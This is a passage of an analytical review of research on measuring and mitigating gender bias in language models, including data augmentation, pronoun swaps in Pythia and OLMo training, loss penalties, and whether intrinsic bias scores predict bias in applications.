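The researchers tried two versions. Naive swapping replaces every gendered word on the list. Grammatical swapping chooses the right form for *her* and leaves a word alone if it refers to someone with a proper name, to avoid turning *Queen Elizabeth* into *King Elizabeth*. They also tried removing gender from the embeddings of a trained model. These are the results of their paired-sentence test on WikiText-2:

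| Treatment | Average bias | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.054 | 83.39 |
| Grammatical swaps | 0.029 | 84.03 |
| Naive swaps | 0.008 | 83.63 |
| Gender removed from the embeddings | 0.015 | 1,128.15 |

Naive swapping reduced the bias by 85% and hardly changed the perplexity. Since the network design and the test stayed the same, this is good evidence that the text caused most of the measured bias. A low bias score can be misleading on its own. The model in the last row has low bias, but its perplexity is above 1,000, so it has lost most of its ability to predict text.

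Lu and colleagues also measured bias during training. On the original text, bias grew as the loss fell. With naive swapping, it rose briefly and then stayed close to 0. Two models trained on the same text can therefore have different bias scores just because one trained for longer.

### Why some bias survives

The grammatical version leaves the text unbalanced. Suppose half the gendered words near *doctor*, and half of those in the whole corpus, refer to named people and stay as they are. In the invented corpus used earlier, *doctor* had 60 of the 100,000 female co-occurrences and 240 of the 200,000 male ones. After augmentation, the counts would be:

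| | Near female words | Near male words |
|---|---|---|
| *doctor* | 60 + 120 + 30 = 210 | 240 + 30 + 120 = 390 |
| All target words | 250,000 | 350,000 |

Each sum in the first row adds the original count, the words swapped from the other gender, and the copied words that did not change. The bias score of *doctor* moves closer to 0, from −0.69 to −0.28. Wikipedia has many articles about named people, so this exception could easily account for much of the remaining 0.029.

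Naive swapping has no such exception, yet it left a bias of 0.008, a difference of 0.8% between two probabilities. Noise alone could explain a difference this small, because *he* and *she* start with different random embeddings and training does not make them identical. Noise may also explain part of the bias left in Qian and colleagues' augmented model.

Bias can also come from text that the researchers did not change. Lu and colleagues applied grammatical swapping to a coreference system whose pretrained embeddings came from a different corpus. The average absolute bias fell from 2.95 to 0.93, and the average signed bias fell from 2.74 to 0.07, so the overall preference for men had almost disappeared, but individual occupations still leaned one way or the other. In a second coreference system, augmentation reduced the bias from 3.00 to 1.03, and also removing gender from the pretrained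 embeddings reduced it to 0.51, so the embeddings had evidently contributed some of the bias. The language model does not have this source of bias because it learned its embeddings from WikiText-2.

The paired-sentence test also favors the augmentation, because it uses words that the augmentation swaps. The list of swapped words does not include first names, so if the original text links *Mary* with nursing, the augmented text contains that link twice. A test based on names could find as much bias as before.

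### Swapping pronouns near the end of training

In *Pythia*, Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2023) changed the training text of much larger models. They trained the 16 Pythia models, which have between 70 million and 12 billion parameters, on public text in a known order and saved 154 versions of each during training. Researchers can return to a saved version and repeat the rest of the training with one change.

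For four model sizes, from 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, the researchers reran training on the last 21 billion tokens (7% of the total) with masculine pronouns replaced by feminine ones. For the 1.4-billion-parameter model, they also did this with the last 63 billion tokens (21%). Unlike counterfactual data augmentation, this method replaces pronouns in only one direction, so the modified text has far more feminine pronouns than masculine ones instead of a balance.

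They measured bias in two ways. The first test, based on the WinoBias sentences, checks whether the model picks *him* or *her* to replace a phrase such as *the librarian*. A score of 1 means that it always picks the stereotypical pronoun, and 0.5 means no bias. The second, CrowS-Pairs, counts how often the model gives a stereotyped sentence a lower perplexity than a less stereotyped version. Both measures fell at every size tested. On the WinoBias test, the largest of the four models went from favouring the stereotypical pronoun to favouring the other one. Biderman and colleagues chart the sizes of these changes but don't give exact figures.

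Because the text and its order were otherwise the same, the swapped pronouns are the most likely cause of the lower scores. The models may have learned only a general preference for female pronouns, without any change in how they associate pronouns with particular jobs. If *her* is the stereotypical answer to half the questions, a model that always answers *her* scores exactly 0.5, so such a preference could explain a fall towards 0.5. The largest model's fall below 0.5 is harder to explain this way.

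The experiment also shows that the most recent training text can have a disproportionate effect on a bias score. In the largest of the four models, the last 21 billion tokens reversed a preference that had formed over the previous 279 billion. A bias score can therefore depend on the order of the training text, and is not a simple average over all of it.

### Rewriting documents that mention a profession

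Nadkarni, Elazar and colleagues (2025), in *Rewriting History*, made a more selective change to the training of OLMo 2, an open model. They used pairs of WinoBias sentences, such as *The developer argued with the designer because she did not like the design* and the same sentence with *he*, and had the model choose which profession the pronoun referred to. The researchers selected pairs that the model answered correctly with the stereotypical pronoun and incorrectly with the other one.

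They then took a short stretch of the training text and found the documents that mentioned the professions in these pairs. In those documents, they changed masculine pronouns to feminine ones for professions stereotyped as male, and did the reverse for professions stereotyped as female. They then repeated that stretch of training with the altered text.

| Model size | Stereotype targeted | Sentence pairs | Documents changed | Tokens changed |
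|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion parameters | Male | 82 | 12.1% | 0.6% |
| 1 billion parameters | Female | 91 | 7.1% | 0.7% |
| 7 billion parameters | Male | 29 | 7.7% | 0.4% |
| 7 billion parameters | Female | 18 | 4.5% | 0.4% |

Bias, measured as the model's accuracy with stereotypical pronouns minus its accuracy with the others, fell in all four experiments. The smaller model started with the larger bias and showed the larger drop. Nadkarni and colleagues present these effects only in a chart. With 18 pairs, one changed answer moves the accuracy by 5.6 percentage points, so the results for the larger model are less precise.

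The smaller model repeated 500 of its first 6,000 training steps for the intervention, and the larger one repeated 150 of its first 2,150. If every step covers the same amount of text, the swaps changed less than 0.06% of the tokens that either model had processed by then.

Selecting pairs in which the model had just shown bias exaggerates the starting figure, as with Bordia and Bowman's example words. To deal with this, the researchers also repeated the same stretch of training with the original text and compared the two results. They ran each version three times because even identical text and starting points gave slightly different models, which they attribute to how the work is divided between processors. The Pythia study reports no such repeats, so some of its smaller changes could be differences between runs.

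This experiment is also better evidence about associations because the possible answers are professions, and making *she* more common overall would not by itself favour *developer* over *designer*. But the program changed every relevant pronoun in a document, whether or not it referred to the person with that job. The result therefore shows that pronouns somewhere in the same document matter, but not how close they have to be to the profession's name.

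The unchanged text from earlier in training may explain why the intervention was only partly effective. Nadkarni and colleagues found something similar with facts such as the capital of France. Removing recent documents that mentioned both *Paris* and *France* made the model less likely to learn the fact, but the model still did far better than a baseline that always gave the most common answer. Removing every recent document that mentioned either name lowered its performance to the baseline. Counting how often two words appear together seems to capture only part of what a model learns about them.

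### Preferences without gendered words

In *Are Models Biased on Text without Gender-Related Language?*, Belem, Seshadri and colleagues (2024) tested whether models prefer one gender in sentences whose words have little association with gender. They had ChatGPT write sentences that make sense with either pronoun, such as *We appreciate that he's here*, and added sentences from two existing tests. They then removed any sentence containing a word strongly associated with gender in the Pile, Pythia's training text. They counted a model as neutral on a sentence if it gave neither version more than 1.65 times the probability of the other.

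The 28 models were neutral on only 9% to 41% of sentences with up to five words. Filtering out gendered words changed these shares by at most 1.3 percentage points. Belem and colleagues conclude that gender-related words are not the only source of bias.

The preferences could still come from the training text. The filter does not correct for the base rate, so if *he* were twice as common as *she* in contexts like these, a model that matched the text perfectly would fail on every sentence. Weak associations can also combine. Ten words that are each 1.1 times as common near male words would together multiply the odds of *he* by about 2.6, assuming their effects are independent.

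These explanations do not account for the differences between models. The seven sizes of Pythia in the main results trained on the same text in the same order, but the neutral share before filtering ranged from 12% to 31%, with no consistent trend by size. The direction varied too. The table shows the percentage of short sentences that leaned female minus the percentage that leaned male:

| Model | Female minus male |
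|---|---|
| OLMo 7B | 48 points |
| Pythia 12B | 21 points |
| OPT 6.7B | −51 points |
| Mixtral 8x7B | −52 points |

OPT's training text included part of the Pile, yet OPT leaned in the opposite direction from Pythia. On the two older tests, both about occupations, all the models leaned male by more than 40 points. Even the direction of a model's overall preference can therefore depend on the test sentences as well as the training text.

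### A female lean with no clear source

In OLMo 3, the first stage of tuning raised the odds of a female character to 2.31 times those of the base model. Gadhia and colleagues looked for a cause in that stage's training text, about 2.1 million instructions with answers. The text contains 7.7% more female words than male ones (2,412,130 versus 2,239,724). On a logarithmic scale, that surplus is less than a tenth the size of the increase in the odds.

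This comparison is fair only if the earlier training text was balanced. Gadhia and colleagues did not count the gendered words in that much larger text, although Thaler and colleagues did so for the older OLMo. If male words outnumbered female ones in the earlier text by 1.4 to 1, moving to a 7.7% female surplus would change the ratio by a factor of about 1.5, which is a larger shift but still well below 2.31.

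Men outnumber women among the workers mentioned in the tuning text, but this is also weaker evidence than it seems. The classifier that measured it processed only the users' instructions, and tuning usually trains a model to produce the answers. If the answers describe more women than the instructions do, the text could explain more of the shift than these figures suggest.

It is also unclear whether the later stages added to the female lean, because the 95% intervals overlap: 1.72 to 3.11 for the first stage, 1.65 to 4.65 for the second, and 2.14 to 4.62 for the third. All three exclude 1, so the increase over the base model is clear.

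### Reading a score back into the text

A researcher with a single model and no access to its training text can say little about how strong an association is in that text. Suppose *he* is 1.5 times as probable as *she* after a sentence about a doctor. The text may have had the same ratio, or a more extreme one that the model only partly learned. Or the text may have mentioned men more often in general, with no specific link between doctors and men. The ranking of occupations is a better guide than their scores, because a higher overall probability of *he* shifts every score in the same direction. If *nurse* is more strongly associated with women than *engineer* is, across several wordings and training runs, the text probably contains that difference.

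Someone who can retrain the model could measure the relationship directly by adding invented job titles to the training text, each with a different share of female pronouns, from 10% to 90%, and measuring the resulting scores. Varying the number of mentions would show how common a word has to be before its score reflects the text. The findings would apply only to models with the same design and amount of training, and the Pythia results suggest that they would also depend on how late in training the invented words appeared.

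## Whether the measures agree with one another and with bias in use

Trying to reduce a model's bias also tests the measures. If co-occurrence scores, paired-sentence tests and distances between embeddings all reflect the same bias, they should fall together when that bias falls. If one falls while another rises, at least one of them is measuring something else. For word-level models, the most useful comparisons come from two debiasing methods that add a term to the training loss.

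### Two additions to the loss

Bordia and Bowman penalise gender information in the embeddings. They take the difference between the embeddings of each gendered pair, such as *man* and *woman*, and find the few directions that account for half the variation in these differences. The penalty is:

penalty = λ × ‖NB‖²

N holds the embeddings of the neutral words, and B holds the gender directions. NB contains each neutral word's components along those directions, and the double bars with the exponent mean squaring all the components and adding them up. For one direction and three words with components of 0.5, −0.2 and 0.1, the sum is 0.25 + 0.04 + 0.01 = 0.30. The penalty weight, λ, sets how much this sum matters compared with predicting the text well.

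The reported results are for a penalty on the input embeddings only, because penalising the output embeddings as well raised the perplexity much more. The rest of the network can therefore still learn gender associations. Training can also lower the penalty by shrinking all the embeddings, without changing which words are relatively close to *he* or *she*.

Qian and colleagues work on the model's output instead. Their loss pushes the two words of each gendered pair towards equal probability:

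equalising loss = λ × (1/G) Σ |ln [p(female word) / p(male word)]|

G is the number of pairs. If *she* has a probability of 0.08 and *he* 0.20, that pair adds |ln 0.4|, or 0.92, to the sum. The loss doesn't affect the balance between pairs, so *congressman* and *congresswoman* can together remain rarer than *actor* and *actress*. But it applies at every position in the text, even after *The king took off*, where *his* should be far more probable than *her*. Qian and colleagues leave a context-sensitive version for future work.

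### The same text through two windows

These are Bordia and Bowman's results for the Penn Treebank, with the fixed ten-word window and the unlimited one:

| Penalty weight, λ | Mean absolute bias, fixed | Mean absolute bias, unlimited | Slope, fixed | Slope, unlimited | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.74 | 2.23 | 0.40 | 0.38 | 62.56 |
| 0.001 | 0.69 | 2.43 | 0.34 | 0.35 | 62.69 |
| 0.01 | 0.63 | 2.56 | 0.31 | 0.36 | 62.83 |
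| 0.1 | 0.64 | 2.30 | 0.33 | 0.24 | 62.48 |
| 0.5 | 0.70 | 2.91 | 0.39 | 0.38 | 62.50 |
| 0.8 | 0.76 | 3.43 | 0.45 | 0.26 | 63.36 |
| 1.0 | 0.84 | 2.42 | 0.38 | −0.30 | 62.63 |

With the fixed window, the mean absolute bias falls from 0.74 to 0.63 and then rises to 0.84, higher than in the untreated model. Bordia and Bowman attribute the rise to the model becoming unstable as perplexity increases. But perplexity hardly changes, and at the highest weight it is within 0.1 of the untreated model's. They report no repeated runs, so variation between training runs could explain part of both changes.

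The two windows also give different results for the same generated text. At a weight of 0.01, where the fixed-window average is lowest, the unlimited-window average is higher than for the untreated model. Across the seven rows, the correlation between the two averages is about 0.17. The slopes differ even more at a weight of 1.0, where the model reproduces the training text's associations about as well as it did without treatment when measured with the fixed window, but tends to reverse them when measured with the unlimited window.

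Bordia and Bowman write that the fixed and unlimited windows show the same pattern. They do on WikiText-2, where a weight of 0.01 lowers both averages. On the Daily Mail, however, a weight of 0.1 lowers the fixed-window average from 0.51 to 0.38 but raises the unlimited-window average from 0.43 to 0.85.

### One penalty, opposite verdicts

Qian and colleagues compared the penalty, their own loss and counterfactual data augmentation on the same Daily Mail text:

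| | Untreated | Embedding penalty | Augmentation | Equalising loss, λ = 0.1 | Equalising loss, λ = 1 | Loss (λ = 0.5) plus augmentation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw co-occurrence bias | 0.531 | 0.381 | 0.208 | 0.459 | 0.218 | 0.205 |
| Normalised co-occurrence bias | 0.282 | 0.329 | 0.149 | 0.208 | 0.153 | 0.145 |
| Gender ratio | 1.415 | 1.028 | 1.037 | 1.463 | 1.049 | 1.012 |
| Gender given occupation | 1.447 | 1.861 | 0.703 | 0.013 | 0.000 | 0.000 |
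| Occupation given gender | 97.762 | 108.740 | 56.82 | 2.326 | 0.999 | 0.153 |
| Embedding bias | 0.528 | 0.373 | 0.268 | 0.018 | 0.002 | 0.000 |
| Perplexity | 117.8 | 114.4 | 118.0 | 118.7 | 121.0 | 118.0 |

Embedding bias is how much closer the occupations' embeddings are to one word of each gendered pair than to the other.

The embedding penalty lowers raw co-occurrence bias by 28% and embedding bias by 29%. But it raises normalised co-occurrence bias by 17%, bias for gender given occupation by 29%, and bias for occupation given gender by 11%. A researcher could therefore report the penalty as a success or a failure, depending on the measure chosen. Qian and colleagues tuned the penalty weight and reported their best result, so a badly chosen weight is unlikely to explain the mixed results.

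The gender ratio explains the fall in raw bias. The surplus of male words in the untreated model's text gives even a word unrelated to gender a raw score of 0.35. The penalty lowers that score to 0.03. Female words appear almost as often as male words in the treated model's text, but the model associates particular words with one gender at least as strongly as before.

The other measures agree better than this column suggests. Normalised bias and both paired-sentence measures rise with the embedding penalty and fall with every other treatment in the table. But the changes differ in size. The equalising loss with a weight of 0.1 cuts normalised bias by 26% but gender given occupation by 99%.

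### When the training target is also the test

The "gender given occupation" measure averages the same log ratios as the equalising loss, over the same 223 pairs. The only difference is that the measure computes them after sentences about occupations, while the loss computes them everywhere. A score of 0.000 therefore shows that the training worked as intended, but it is very little evidence that the model is less biased in any other respect.

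The formula for the loss also suggests how the score can collapse while the generated text changes much less. Suppose that in some context the two words of a pair have a combined frequency of m, and that the more common one makes up a share p of it. Minimising the ordinary loss and the equalising loss together gives this best share:

best share = p − λ / (G × m), but never below 0.5

In the earlier example, *he* and *she* have a combined probability of 0.28 after *The doctor said that*, and *he* makes up 71.4% of it. With λ = 0.1 and 223 pairs, the best share for *he* falls by 0.1 / (223 × 0.28), or 0.0016, to about 71.3%. For *congressman* and *congresswoman*, with a combined frequency of perhaps 1 in 10,000, the same formula allows a reduction far larger than the gap between them, so the two words become exactly equal. Most of the 223 pairs are rare, and the test gives each one the same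 weight as *he* and *she*.

This fits the results for λ = 0.1, where gender given occupation is almost 0 but the gender ratio, which depends mainly on common words, is no lower than in the untreated model. At λ = 1 the ratio falls further than the formula predicts for common pronouns, presumably because a network can't adjust each context separately.

The measure of occupation given gender is better evidence, because the loss doesn't train on it directly. It falls by 99% with the loss at λ = 1 and by 42% with augmentation. Qian and colleagues conclude that changing the data isn't enough and that the model itself needs constraints. The model may instead have stopped distinguishing *he* from *she* at all. Nearly identical embeddings for the two words in each pair would produce an embedding bias as small as 0.002, but a model with such embeddings would also fail to track whether a story is about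 a woman or a man.

Perplexity would rise only slightly even if the model lost the ability to predict gender from context. Suppose 3% of words are gendered, and a model goes from always predicting the right gender to giving each gender equal probability. The loss on each of those words rises by ln 2, or 0.69, but the average over all words rises by only 0.02, which raises perplexity by about 2%. The actual increase at λ = 1 was 2.7%. Checking whether the model still gives *she* a higher probability than *he* after *The bride said that* would settle whether it had lost this ability.

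Augmentation scores 0.149 and the equalising loss 0.153 on co-occurrence, the measure least tied to that loss. Both scores are so close to what may be the chance level for this amount of text that the difference between them means little.

A low bias score has no value if the model predicts words poorly. In the clearest example, Lu and colleagues removed gender from a model's embeddings after training. Its measured bias fell by 72%, but its perplexity rose to 1,128 because the later layers had been trained to work with the old embeddings. A model that gave each of the 33,278 words in WikiText-2's vocabulary the same probability would score exactly 0 on every paired-sentence test.

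Treatments can also interfere with each other in ways that measuring each one separately would not reveal. In one of Lu and colleagues' coreference systems, changing the embeddings after training reduced the average absolute bias to 0.90, about as much as augmentation did. Applying both left it at 2.03, with practically every occupation now leaning female.

### Gender information that survives

The embedding penalty rests on the idea that a word's gender bias is its component along a gender direction. Gonen and Goldberg (2019), in *Lipstick on a Pig*, tested what remains without that component in two sets of published embeddings. Developers had removed the gender direction from the first set after training. The second set's developers had concentrated gender information in a single position during training so that users could drop it.

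Gonen and Goldberg took the 500 words that had leaned most female before treatment and the 500 that had leaned most male. They grouped these into two clusters by the similarity of their treated embeddings, without using the words' original lean. They also trained a classifier on 1,000 strongly biased words and tested it on 4,000 others, where guessing would be right half the time.

| | Clusters match the original lean: before | After | Classifier accuracy: before | After |
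|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gender direction removed | 99.9% | 92.5% | 98.3% | 88.9% |
| Gender confined to one position | 100% | 85.6% | 98.7% | 96.5% |

Removing one direction changes most similarities only slightly. Suppose the embeddings of *nurse* and *receptionist* each have length 1 and a gender component of 0.3, and their similarity is 0.60. Removing the gender component subtracts 0.09 from their dot product and shortens both embeddings, so the similarity becomes 0.51 / 0.91, or 0.56. *Nurse* is no longer closer to *she* than to *he*, but it remains close to *receptionist*, *caregiver* and *teacher*.

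The percentages apply to the most strongly gendered words, and the male and female words also differ in subject. The most male words include *rookie* and *training camp*, and the most female include *breastfeeding* and *petite*, so any method that separates sport from clothing and childcare will do well. Gonen and Goldberg would accept much of this, but they worry that a program screening job applications could learn to prefer men from such words without using *he* or *she*.

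Similarly, Bordia and Bowman think it highly likely that the models they treated contain significant bias that their own measure cannot detect.

### From embedding scores to applications

Lowering embedding scores is worthwhile, even if some gender information remains, if the scores predict how a program treats people. Goldfarb-Tarrant, Marchant and colleagues (2020) tested whether they do, using hundreds of models, in *Intrinsic Bias Metrics Do Not Correlate with Application Bias*. They used the Word Embedding Association Test (WEAT), which measures, for example, whether male words are closer to career words and female words closer to family words. Researchers call such scores intrinsic because they are calculated from the model alone, and call measures of an application's errors extrinsic.

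The researchers both reduced and increased bias to produce embeddings with many different amounts of it. In one method, they removed up to 5% of the training text, choosing sentences that either fit or contradicted stereotypes. In the other, they moved pairs such as *she* and *housekeeper* closer together or farther apart in finished embeddings. They then built a coreference system or a hate speech detector on each set of embeddings and measured the gap in accuracy between groups.

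| Application | Relationship with the embedding score |
|---|---|
| English coreference, word2vec embeddings | Moderate positive correlation |
| English coreference, fastText embeddings | No significant correlation |
| English hate speech, share of hateful tweets found | Positive with one method of changing bias, negative with the other |
| Spanish hate speech about women | No positive correlation |

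The two kinds of embeddings began with opposite gaps in precision, the share of tweets flagged as hate speech that really were hate speech. With fastText, the detector's precision was 10 percentage points higher for hate aimed at men than for hate aimed at women. With word2vec, it was 4 points lower. Goldfarb-Tarrant and colleagues advise against using WEAT to judge models but still consider it a good way to describe bias in human writing.

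The relationship was clearest for coreference, probably because both the application test and WEAT use common career words. A reanalysis, *Analyzing Correlations Between Intrinsic and Extrinsic Bias Metrics of Static Word Embeddings* (2024), calculated the embedding score with words from the application tests. The correlations for coreference became moderate to high, but those for hate speech remained weak or absent. Even embeddings with a WEAT score of 0 produced a coreference gap of about 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1.

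*Choose Your Lenses* (2022) found that an intrinsic measure correlated strongly with application bias when both used the same dataset, but explained only 2.5% of the variation when calculated on a different one. Such correlations seem to depend heavily on shared words and sentences, so a high correlation for coreference gives little reason to expect a high one elsewhere.

### Short prompts against stories and exercises

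Newer models are often used to write text, which makes the comparison more direct. In *Bias in Language Models*, Lum, Anthis and colleagues (2024) compared short tests with three realistic tasks: a bedtime story about a child who grows up to have a certain job, a profile of an imagined product user, and a short paragraph for someone learning English. They used 40 occupations, half held mostly by women and half mostly by men, and classified each text by its pronouns.

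They calculated the same three scores for the short and long texts:

neutrality = average of |P(male) − P(female)|

skew = average of [P(male) − P(female)]

stereotype = average of [P(stereotypical) − P(counter-stereotypical)]

The short versions of neutrality and skew prompted the model with an occupation followed by *is*, as in *accountant is*, and used the probabilities it gave to male and female words. For the short stereotype test, the model had to identify which of two people a pronoun referred to in the 3,160 WinoBias sentences. The seven models were three sizes of Llama 2 and four of Flan-PaLM, all tuned to follow instructions.

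The 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 model was the least biased of the three Llama 2 models on all three short tests. On realistic text, it was the least biased in two of nine comparisons (three scores on each of three tasks). A model picked at random would be the least biased in three of the nine on average.

Nine comparisons of the same three models can't rule out a modest relationship. In the published version, Lum, Anthis and colleagues (2025) extended the comparison to nine models and again found no significant correlation between the short and long tests. With nine models, a correlation has to exceed about 0.67 to be significant, so this result doesn't rule out a moderate one either. Even so, these results give no evidence that a model with a better score on the short tests is a better choice for writing stories.

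The short test may be part of the problem. English sentences hardly ever begin with *Accountant is*, and Lum and colleagues rescaled the male and female probabilities to add up to 1. If both were tiny before rescaling, the score would depend on words the model would almost never produce. Chen, West and Gonen left tuned models out of their own next-word test because of such tiny probabilities. Even if this prompt fails, *The doctor said that* may still work in a word-level model.

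The three realistic tasks also agreed poorly with one another. A model could be the least biased when writing stories but not when writing user profiles, so no short test, however well designed, could predict bias in all three. *Do Biased Models Have Biased Thoughts?* (2025) notes that critics first doubted that measures based on embeddings and probabilities predict discriminatory decisions, and that researchers have more recently questioned whether measures based on generated text correlate with each other.

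### Associations and decisions

A model may reproduce a stereotype in a test without the stereotype affecting its decisions when better information is available. *Status Association Does Not Reliably Predict Decision Leakage* (Abdullah X, 2026) tested this with Chilean surnames that suggest social status. The study is about status rather than gender, but it measures associations and decisions separately in eight recent models, which few gender studies do.

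In the association test, each model saw only a surname and divided 100 points among universities or schools of different prestige. Seven of the eight models gave high-status institutions significantly more points for surnames linked to the elite than for common surnames. In the decision test, the models scored profiles that differed only in surname for university places, jobs, research fellowships and legal aid. Gemini 3.6 Flash had the largest association, a gap of 62.1 points, but it scored the two groups of applicants practically the same.

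The correlation between association and decision across the eight models was 0.20, with a 95% interval from about −0.59 to 0.79. That interval is too wide to conclude much from this result alone. A finer comparison of 80 combinations of model and surname pair gave a correlation of 0.07, which is better evidence against a strong relationship.

In five of the models, the difference in decisions was small enough to meet the study's preset standard for practical equivalence. The decisions varied so little that no association score could have predicted much of the variation. The profiles also contained four kinds of relevant evidence, from which Abdullah X calculated a correct score in advance. A surname might matter more when a model has less evidence to use. Something similar could be true of gender. The word *he* may be more probable than *she* after *The doctor said that* because the sentence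 contains no other evidence of the doctor's gender.

### What a valid measure would have to show

Blodgett, Barocas and colleagues (2020), in *Language (Technology) is Power*, attribute the difficulty to the measures' purpose. They surveyed 146 papers on bias in language technology and found that the papers' motivations were often vague and their measures poorly matched to those motivations. They recommend stating which behaviour is harmful, in what way, to whom and why. A reader can't tell any of this from a mean absolute bias of 0.70, because it averages over words as different as *lawyer* and *Katherine*.

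Bommasani and Liang (2024), in *Trustworthy Social Bias Measurement*, turned methods from the social sciences into eight tests for a measure, and applied them to five measures of their own:

| Criterion | How they tested it |
|---|---|
| Passes basic checks | Strongly stereotyped professions lean the expected way |
| Matches the definition of bias | Each step of the formula corresponds to part of the definition |
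| Agrees with other credible measures | Automatic counts correlate with human judgments of the same text |
| Predicts related things | Scores for 104 professions track American employment |
| Helps to answer research questions | They studied amplification and bias treatments |
| Has good consequences when used | A benchmark has adopted the measures; the effects are still unknown |
| Different people get the same result | Five researchers labelled 40 passages with high agreement |
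| Small choices matter little | Scores stay stable with other word lists and formulas |

Their definition measures bias against a stated baseline. In text, they count the passages that mention a profession alongside words for only one gender, convert the counts to shares, and add up the absolute differences from the baseline. If *doctor* appears in 60 passages with only female words and 240 with only male words, the shares are 20% and 80%. The bias is then 0.3 + 0.3 = 0.6 against an even split, or 0.2 + 0.2 = 0.4 against a workforce that is 40% female.

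The second criterion exposes a flaw in an earlier measure for embeddings. The measure in effect added a word's similarity to *man* and its similarity to *woman* instead of subtracting one from the other, so a word equally close to both could get a high score. Its scores had either no correlation or a negative correlation with employment, and treatments designed to lower them always raised the bias on Bommasani and Liang's measure.

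They also compared eight treatments for reducing bias in embeddings. Each reduced bias on the measure it targeted, but seven increased bias on the researchers' own measure. The formula for that measure may contribute to this, because it divides a word's similarity to male words and its similarity to female words by the sum of the two. If a treatment lowered these similarities from 0.30 and 0.20 to 0.06 and 0.03, the difference between them would shrink from 0.10 to 0.03, but it would grow from 20% to 33% of the sum. Whether the difference or the percentage better represents the remaining bias depends on how an application uses the embeddings.

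Bommasani and Liang's eight tests omit the most obvious one, whether their measures agree with earlier ones, because the two researchers considered none of the earlier measures trustworthy enough to serve as a standard. That is reasonable, but it leaves employment figures as the main outside check, and a measure can track who holds which job without predicting how a model will affect people.

### The case for a narrow measure

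A measure that fails some of these tests might still be useful for comparing models. HELM, the benchmark that adopted Bommasani and Liang's measures, uses them to compare more than 30 language models under the same conditions. A score can rank models without capturing every kind of bias, as long as models with lower scores actually show less of the kind it is meant to measure.

Recent research offers some evidence that intrinsic bias scores agree on which treatment works better. *Context-Aware Counterfactual Data Augmentation for Gender Bias Mitigation in Language Models* (2026) reports that a newer form of augmentation beats the standard one on every intrinsic score it used, for both BERT and GPT-2. But these scores all measure the model itself, so their agreement doesn't show that the newer form also reduces bias in applications.

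Such a comparison can also change with the test sentences or the category of bias measured. *Evaluating and Mitigating Anti-LGBTQ Biases in German and Multilingual Language Models* (2026) scored the same treated models with two sets of test sentences. The average bias score fell by 9.9% on one set, a small one, and hardly changed on the other. *No Free Lunch in Language Model Bias Mitigation?* (2025) applied four treatments to ten models. Reducing one category of bias, such as gender, often shifted others, such as race or religion, which a ranking by gender bias alone would not show.

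The argument for a narrow measure is strongest when the application does exactly what the test does. Bordia and Bowman mention on-screen keyboards, where the next-word distribution determines what the user sees. Suppose a keyboard suggests the three most probable words. With the invented probabilities for *The doctor said that*, it would suggest *he*, *the* and *she*. If the probability of *she* fell from 0.08 to 0.04, the keyboard would replace it with *it*, which has a probability of 0.05, and the user would no longer see a female pronoun. A fall from 0.08 to 0.06 would change the bias score but not the suggestions.
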